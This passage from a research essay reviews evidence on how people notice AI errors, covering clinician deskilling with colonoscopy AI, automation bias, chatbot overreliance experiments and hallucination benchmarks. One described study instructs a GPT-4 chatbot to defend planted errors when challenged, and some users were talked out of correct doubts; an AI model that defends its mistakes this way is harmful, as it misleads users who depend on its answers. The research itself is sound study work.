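With the better tool, the expert's alerts are about as trustworthy as the other user's were with the worse one, so the expert has much more reason to keep checking than the other user does. Most of the expert's advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. If the user with rough knowledge learned to sense 80% of errors but stayed as suspicious of correct outputs, only 7% of their alerts with the better tool would be real. If they still sensed 40% of errors but became suspicious of only 1% of correct outputs, 17% would be real. Knowing what correct but surprising outputs look like may therefore be more valuable than knowing more ways the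 tool can go wrong.

Prior knowledge only partly protects experts from an AI's errors. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists did much better than beginners when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they still rated fewer than half of those images correctly.

Reserving tools for experts would also deny them to some people who have no expert to turn to. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. A strict version of the rule would forbid the use the system was made for. The rule also wouldn't help with general chatbots.

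### Whether doctors lose the skill

Another difficulty with the proposal is that experts may use their knowledge less once an AI does part of the work. Since they keep that knowledge sharp by using it, they would then become worse at catching the AI's errors while still counting as experts.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the video and mark suspicious spots. If the AI misses a growth, the doctor can catch the error only by spotting the growth unaided, so protecting patients from the AI's misses depends on the doctor's own skill at finding growths.

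Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. According to Zhou's (2025) review in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, they compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed.

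Because this was an observational study, the drop may have had other causes. Zhou points out that the patients before and after differed in some respects, and that statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

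A change of habit could still make doctors worse at catching the AI's misses. In a letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over images that an AI was marking. They infer that doctors wait for the marks instead of searching systematically. In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues interpret the drop as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give their attention to others, such as examining the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. Budzyń and his co-authors replied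 that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before using the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no change in either group's performance between the first and last periods.

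The Norwegian and Polish studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is compatible with odds of finding a polyp anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher after using the AI than before. The Polish estimate, which used a different measure, was 31% lower. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss that large, but not against a smaller one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

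Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This offers limited reassurance, because people who rely on AI usually keep using it, and they need to catch its errors while they do.

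Other studies of colonoscopy are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues report that Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after an AI was introduced and found that their unaided detection rates held steady, with the doctors who were best at detection improving faster. But doctors may improve over three years whatever tools they use, and this could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later did better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

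Pilots have long worked with automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots largely kept their manual skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues cite other research in which manual skills declined too. If AI has the effect that Casner and colleagues found, people could remain good at a task while losing the ability to tell when the machine is wrong.

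### Whether students acquire it

Students who rely on AI may never acquire the knowledge that experts risk losing. In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Of these, 191 had an AI assistant that would supply a solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone the same three problems. Those who had used AI did worse and were less persistent. The test was short and came immediately afterwards, though, and annoyance at losing the assistant may explain some of the difference.

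*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises other experiments with similar results. Compared with students who never had AI, secondary school students with unrestricted access to it did better in maths practice but worse once they no longer had it. A version designed as a tutor avoided most of this harm. Programmers who could use AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. In an experiment on judging whether claims are true, people did better while the AI was helping them, but over the weeks they became less accurate on new claims they judged straight after using it. That last result bears most directly on hidden errors, because chatbot users have to judge unfamiliar claims. But Karny and colleagues found that help from AI brought an immediate benefit and no detectable loss of skill later, so the harm isn't inevitable.

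In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. People who were struggling may have been more likely to ask, which would explain some of the gap. The paper concludes that how much people think for themselves while the AI is available matters more than whether they use it.

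Education researchers call one way of giving up this thinking "metacognitive laziness", a term from a randomised study described in *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026). Students who wrote essays with help from ChatGPT did about as well as those helped by a human expert, but they planned and monitored their own work noticeably less. A student who no longer monitors the work is also less likely to feel that something in it is wrong.

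Yan and colleagues found a positive association between AI use and critical thinking among 421 Chinese undergraduates. But the students rated their own skills, and people who work with AI can badly misjudge how well they are doing. Some of the evidence that AI use weakens skills also relies on self-ratings. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that among people surveyed three times, the share who saw AI as a normal part of regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, while confidence in checking even simple answers fell. The paper interprets this as an erosion of skill, but people could also lose confidence because they had learned how often they were wrong, which would make them safer users.

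### Thinking with tools as a normal condition

Clark is more optimistic. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which fluidly combine the brain with resources outside it, and that recognising this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises. If he is right, it is a mistake to judge people only by what they can do without their tools, such as judging an accountant only by how fast they work without a calculator.

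But long experience with tools doesn't guarantee that people will notice when a new one fails. Calculators rarely give wrong answers to sums that users enter correctly, and a user who presses the wrong key can often catch the mistake with a rough estimate. *Position* (2026), an essay that also treats AI as an extension of the mind, argues that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it takes over the work of weighing evidence and comparing alternatives, through which people become experts. The essay doesn't treat some loss of skill as alarming in itself and attributes the harm to delegating without any structure.

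Which skills people can safely give up depends on what it takes to catch the tool's errors. A child with a calculator needs to be able to estimate but could forget long division without much risk. An endoscopist needs to keep the whole skill, because finding a growth the AI missed takes the same skill as finding one without the AI. Many uses of chatbots fall between these two cases. A lawyer who no longer drafts contracts might still recognise a bad clause, but would probably find it harder to notice that a necessary one was missing.

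## How often people notice AI errors in experiments

Researchers could find out whether that lawyer would notice the missing clause by deleting one from a contract and asking her to review it. In most experiments on AI errors, researchers similarly plant errors in a system's output, or choose tasks on which it tends to fail, and see what people do with the result. The simplest experiments give people no special help, so they show how well users notice errors on their own.

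### Why agreement is a poor measure

Accepting wrong AI output is *overreliance*, and rejecting correct output is *underreliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means telling correct output from incorrect output and acting on the difference. Many studies report how often people agree with the AI, but the agreement rate alone doesn't measure appropriate reliance. If an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person who agrees with 90 of its answers may have rejected all 10 errors, or may have accepted all 10 and rejected 10 correct answers.

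| User | Times the user agrees with the AI | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Rejects only the errors | 90 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100 |
| Rejects ten correct outputs | 90 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 80 |

Two of these users agree with the AI 90 times, although one catches every error and the other catches none. The accuracy of the final answers is also a poor guide, because the user who accepts everything gets 90 right without noticing any errors. The share of errors caught is not enough either, since a user who rejected all 100 outputs would catch every error. Researchers therefore need to report both how many wrong outputs people accept and how many correct ones they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried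 to measure appropriate reliance and found that 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance.

Ten of the 22 used a newer approach from Max Schemmer and colleagues, in which people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and may then change their own. Its measure of resistance to errors is *relative self-reliance*:

relative self-reliance = (cases where the person starts right, the AI is wrong and the person stays right) ÷ (all cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong).

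If a doctor starts with the right diagnosis in 20 cases that the AI gets wrong, and keeps it in 15 of them, her relative self-reliance is 75%. The measure leaves out cases in which her first answer and the AI's are both wrong, which include the errors she is least able to see. Asking for her answer first also makes her think about the case before she sees the AI's answer, and chatbot users rarely think first. Since 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, their results may overstate how alert users normally are.

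*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes relying on an answer from doubting it and trying to verify it, both of which can come before reliance. Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and fail to find the error. By the paper's count, six of the 18 studies it lists examined verification and only two examined scepticism. In the studies that did not examine scepticism, it is usually unclear whether people who used a wrong answer ever doubted it.

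### Monitoring machines before chatbots

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 people operate a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. People caught about four-fifths of the missed faults when reliability varied, but only about a third when it was constant. In a second experiment, participants who only had to watch the engine detected its faults well. The faults were visible, but people stopped looking for them when they had other work to do.

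In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants had gauges that were always correct, and some also had an automated aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, people who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had only the gauges. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself *automation bias*.

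In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of computer advice in medicine and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

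Experiments with current AI have repeatedly confirmed that wrong advice misleads people, including professionals. Fewer have tested whether steady reliability makes people less watchful, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly explored how reliance develops over time. The closest modern test may be a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. The AI gave recommendations about candidates rather than writing text, but the result suggests that people still relax when a tool seems good.

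### Working with a chatbot that defends its mistakes

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 77 people from two universities did three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4. In one, they ranked 15 items by how useful each would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. They also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors for the summary task and 20 for the trip task, such as wrong admission prices. They instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors when anyone challenged it.

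In both survival scenarios, using the chatbot made people's rankings less like the experts' than when they worked alone. Some of its errors contradicted common knowledge. In the moon scenario, experts ranked oxygen tanks first and matches, which won't burn without air, last. The chatbot ranked the oxygen eighth and the matches third. People could already do this task fairly well. In a pilot study, before the researchers planted any errors, they placed the oxygen near third and the matches near eleventh on average.

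For the other two tasks, Liu and colleagues show how widely people's scores varied but give no average detection rate. They scored people by the share of planted errors left in the final text. This can overstate how many errors people noticed, because a person who cut a sentence to save space would get credit for catching the error in it.

The researchers also recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and found five behaviour patterns associated with high or low scores. In trip planning, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who kept few did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the survival task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot returned to it for each choice, while others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves. People who kept many errors in their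 summaries tended to scroll quickly and move long blocks of text, while those who kept few corrected individual words. Some people read the task page before turning to the chatbot, and nobody in the groups with high overreliance showed this pattern.

In the fifth pattern, nine people paused and then questioned the chatbot about its ranking. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" They had evidently noticed a problem, but they raised it with the chatbot that had made the error and then accepted its answer. One participant who disagreed with the chatbot said "it convinced me". A feeling that something is wrong, which is central to Naeem and Hauser's account, was not enough to protect these users.

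The other patterns are weaker evidence about what people noticed. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also copies its errors, so the link between pasting and errors is partly automatic. Participants also had only 15 minutes for each task and were told to use the chatbot, so some may have copied its text because they were short of time rather than because they believed it.

### When checking is one click away

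In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could easily check an answer by clicking a button that opened a web search, and they were free to use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

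Most people either visited at least one non-AI website for every question (82 people) or never visited one (63). People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other websites. An answer being wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

This chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people checked its wrong answers no more often than its correct ones, and they did not look at outside websites more often as they went through the questions. This is the worrying result for Naeem and Hauser, because their condition requires that a user would notice when a process becomes unreliable. People had only six questions and no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how unreliable the chatbot was, but users of real chatbots often get no feedback either.

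In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a participant agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong, so participants were not following it blindly. About half of them used a version with emojis and a warm, enthusiastic tone. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as those of participants who used a neutral version.

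Visiting more non-AI websites did not make people more accurate, possibly because Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in search results as the wrong answer to each question. For example, the chatbot said that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins had done so in an earlier study, but several websites make the same mistake as the chatbot, so people who looked it up could easily have found support for it. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more of them, so they may have been more careful in general.

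The experiment may also underestimate how many people accept whatever a chatbot tells them. The researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, because they judged that these people had made no real effort. That is sensible in a paid survey, but many people use chatbots this way outside experiments. Many other people dropped out when the researchers asked them to install the browser extension.

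People may be even less suspicious of a chatbot when a hospital, airline or employer provides it, but this is unclear. Blanchard and colleagues looked for evidence on these "organization-backed" advisers and found few direct studies of how people handle their errors in real settings. One study in their review, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, gave members of the public language models to help them with ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their ordinary resources. This gap doesn't measure how often people missed the models' errors, because some users had told the model too little about the symptoms.

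### When people see the errors

People do respond to errors that researchers show them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Participants saw it fail once, three times or five times. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 for each diagram it drew correctly. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

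This is a small response to a fivefold rise in errors. Someone who took the tool's record as their own chance of success, and cared only about expected winnings, would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants had reason to bid less because they had to write their own instructions, and they may have been reluctant to judge the tool on ten attempts. Even so, bids fell by less than a quarter, although everyone had seen every failure. Whether the tool failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

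The experiment measured how people react to errors they know about, so it can't show how many they would have found themselves. Participants became only slightly more cautious in response to the errors they saw, and users can't respond to errors they never notice.

### What professionals miss

In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied professionals who read mammograms. Twenty used a program that marked suspicious areas, and 19 read the same images without it. Readers who used the program found 21% of the cancers it failed to mark, while the others found 46%. These cancers were hard to see even without the program, but the absence of a mark seems to have made the professionals much less likely to find them.

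Doctors differ greatly in how well they resist bad advice. In a 2021 study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, 265 physicians read eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Among the 138 radiologists, 28% diagnosed both X-rays with wrong advice correctly, and another 28% got both wrong. Among the 127 doctors with less experience of reading X-rays, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong.

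Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure, with and without AI. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians did worse with flawed ChatGPT recommendations despite their training, which suggests that doctors have a similar problem with language models.

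Some experiments find smaller effects. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of only 7%. But the experts had already committed to an estimate, which may have made them harder to sway than the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

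People also miss AI errors outside medicine, including errors that nobody planted. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants on business tasks, including one they chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. On that task, about 84% of consultants working without AI reached the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those who used it. Since the consultants without AI usually succeeded, most of those who went wrong with GPT-4 probably had the skill to do better.

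### When errors are rare

The tools in these experiments make far more errors than a good tool would. The chatbot that Yazan and colleagues used was wrong half the time, and the advice in the chest X-ray experiment was wrong a quarter of the time. A much lower error rate would be impractical because many participants would see no errors. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, a participant who completes 50 tasks with it has about a 60% chance of seeing none (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

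Research on visual search suggests that people would catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people were about four times as likely to miss an object they were looking for when such objects were rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Training and high stakes evidently do not remove it. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms that showed cancer into a hospital's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a laboratory session where half the images showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

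Haste may explain some of the extra misses. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous response, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People had apparently got used to pressing the "nothing there" button and had pressed it too quickly. But in 2009 Michael Van Wert and colleagues found that many misses remained in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. Slowing down would help with misses caused by haste, but probably not with the ones that remained.

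In a 2017 study by Melina Kunar and colleagues, untrained participants looked for cancers in mammograms and missed a larger share of them when cancers were rare. Correct computer prompts helped, but when the computer failed to mark a cancer, participants were more likely to miss it than if they had had no prompts. Although cancers were rare in that experiment, the computer's mistakes were not necessarily rare. Studies of automation come closer to testing rare machine errors. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo reported in 2007 that people monitored a simulated aircraft system less well when it was more reliable.

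None of this research used a chatbot, and people probably notice errors less often when they use one. A radiologist knows that she is looking for a tumour, but a person who asks a chatbot a question usually wants an answer and isn't looking for errors. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) hypothesise, without offering data, that reliance grows with each satisfactory use and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. This fits the older studies of automation, but Anthis and colleagues found that people responded only modestly to visible errors, which suggests that failures might not fully correct reliance even if they were more frequent.

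Users may miss a larger share of an AI system's errors and still accept fewer errors overall if it makes few enough, as in the earlier example of the improved tool.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on which errors the researchers plant, so it helps to look at many experiments together. In the analysis that Ferrario and colleagues cite, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

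The average conceals an important difference. When people were better at a task than the AI, they tended to do better still with its help. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. A simple formula helps to explain why. Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that are correct, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the user replaces with a right answer, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the user replaces with a wrong one. Then

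accuracy of the two together = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

If an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the user fixes a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *r* of its correct outputs, the user improves on the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ar*. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the user fixes half of its errors. This adds 2.5 percentage points, but spoiling 2.6% of the correct outputs cancels the gain. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the user still fixes half of its errors, spoiling about 0.5% is enough. People who work with a very good AI can therefore spoil very few of its correct outputs before they do worse than the AI alone. A team can fall short of the AI because the person accepts too many errors, rejects too many correct answers, or both, and readers can't tell which from final accuracy alone.

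Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed are older than today's language models. More recent reviews, by Raees and Papangelis and by Blanchard and colleagues, cover newer systems but do not combine the results into a single estimate. Studies that measure reliance in different ways are hard to combine, which is one reason Raees and Papangelis want researchers to agree on how to measure it.

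### Whether people can't notice or don't try

In some experiments, people clearly could have noticed the errors. The participants in the flight simulator monitored the engine well when they had nothing else to do, and Skitka's participants had accurate gauges in front of them. Most of the consultants could probably have solved the problem that GPT-4 got wrong. These people failed because they did not look, or because they relied on the system for a judgement they could have made themselves.

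In other experiments, effort would not have been enough. Steyvers and colleagues asked people only to judge a language model's answers, but most lacked expertise in the subjects and did only slightly better than chance. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some people searched the web for every question, but the web contained the same mistakes. The nine people who questioned the chatbot about its survival rankings noticed a problem and tried to resolve it, but they asked the wrong source.

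It can also be reasonable not to try to check the AI's answers. Yazan and colleagues paid people £0.10 for each correct answer and £12.50 an hour for their time. At that rate, a minute spent checking is worth about £0.21, twice the reward for a correct answer. People might check more when they are choosing a medicine or signing a contract. But real work also has interruptions and deadlines that experiments leave out, and the radiologists who missed rare cancers were doing their ordinary jobs.

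Most of this evidence also comes from people with no particular stake in the task. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants such as paid online workers, and seven only simulated the AI. The age of the models matters less when researchers write the errors themselves, since a plausible false sentence is equally hard to spot whichever model produces it. But newer models make different mistakes, which people may be better or worse at noticing.

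The experiments' short duration is a bigger problem for judging Naeem and Hauser's view. People spent about 20 minutes on average in the study by Yazan and colleagues and an hour and a half in the one by Liu and colleagues. On the non-reflective route, users may need months or years with a tool before they can sense that it is failing. The experiments show that new users of a faulty system often can't sense this, and Naeem and Hauser would accept that finding. To test their claim directly, researchers would have to let people use a reliable tool for months, then secretly make it worse and measure how long users took to notice.

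## How a system can signal that it may be wrong

Users who can't sense that a tool is failing could still find out if the tool signalled it. Naeem and Hauser suggest two ways to do this. EarSpeak could state how confident it is whenever it names an object, and its wearer could learn to rely only on the confident reports. This would save Amna some of the work of discovering for herself which outputs to ignore. Naeem and Hauser also want designers to make AI tools "fail in highly salient ways". If part of EarSpeak breaks, they think it may be safer for the device to shut down than to keep giving its best estimates, because a shutdown makes the wearer stop and think about the device.

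But a shutdown would be dangerous in the middle of a road, and it helps only if the wearer can tell it from normal operation. Amna could not tell what the early EarSpeak's silences meant. Similarly, if an AI scribe can't make out the name of a drug and leaves it out, the note looks complete, whereas a marked gap would prompt the doctor to fill it in.

Both suggestions also assume that something inside the system distinguishes its likely errors from its likely successes. Tests that let language models decline to answer give some idea of whether this is true.

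### How often models are wrong and how often they decline

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of hard factual questions that models can decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point and declining earns nothing, with overall scores reported on a scale from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

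By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version that left out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The published figures imply that the two models behave very differently. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions, wrong on about 22%, and declined or gave a partial answer on the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 58.6%, wrong on 4.6%, and declined or gave a partial answer on the remaining 37%. When Claude Fable 5.1 gave a definite answer, it was wrong about 24% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

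News reports often quote a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood from a language model. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so it measures what a model does when it can't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on only 22% of the questions, but 32% of its responses were not fully correct, so its rate is about 69% (22 ÷ 32). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

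OpenAI's figures for those two models were far lower. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then changed them within hours to 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. These figures come from a different test, so they don't contradict the 51% and 92%, but a user who saw only one set would get a very different impression of the same model than a user who saw only the other.

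A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful. In an earlier ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably knew few of the answers and declined to guess at the rest. The model with the best overall score also doesn't necessarily have the lowest rate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, but its rate was 11%, higher than Gemini 4 Argon's 4%.

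Error rates also depend heavily on the task. In August 2025, leading models added unsupported information to roughly 1% to 5% of their summaries of short documents, according to TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information*. HalluHard, a test from February 2026, consists of 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. Developers have since released better models, but someone who has learned to trust a chatbot's summaries has little evidence about how well it will answer a legal question.

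### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, a model learns the patterns in a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can only guess it. The number of such facts that appear exactly once in the text helps estimate how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. This would happen even if everything in the training text were true.

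A model could still learn to say "I don't know" in later training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

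Their remedy is to tell the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty for mistakes to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline.

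The Artificial Analysis test takes off one point for a wrong answer, so a model needs to be only slightly more than 50% confident for answering to improve its expected score. Rescoring the test's October results with other penalties changes which model scores higher.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
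| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 17 |

The comparison is a little unfair to both models, because they might have declined to answer more often if the question had stated a heavier penalty for wrong answers. But it shows that ranking models by the number of right answers, as most tests do, favours the one that gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules, so their account of later training is a plausible argument about incentives, not an experimental result. Other causes may contribute. For example, in 2024 Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that the people whose ratings developers use to train models were biased against answers that express uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues doubted that special hallucination tests would achieve much while the main tests still rewarded guessing. The drop from 92% to 51% between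 two OpenAI models suggests that developers can reduce guessing anyway, although it doesn't show how.

### Declining the least certain answers

In *selective answering*, a system answers only when its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise declines, so it needs a measure of its confidence. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and about 60% when it states 60%.

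Suppose a well-calibrated system receives 1,000 questions. It is 99% confident about 500 of them, 90% confident about 300 and 60% confident about 200. It will make about 5 errors in the first group, 30 in the second and 80 in the third.

| When the system answers | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% |
| At 90% confidence or more | 800 | 35 | 4.4% |
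| At 99% confidence | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

Declining the 200 least certain questions removes more than two-thirds of the errors, but also loses 120 correct answers. The strictest rule removes almost all the errors, but loses 390 correct answers. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what users do when the system declines. A doctor with a reference book loses a few minutes, but someone with no other source may guess and do worse than the system would have.

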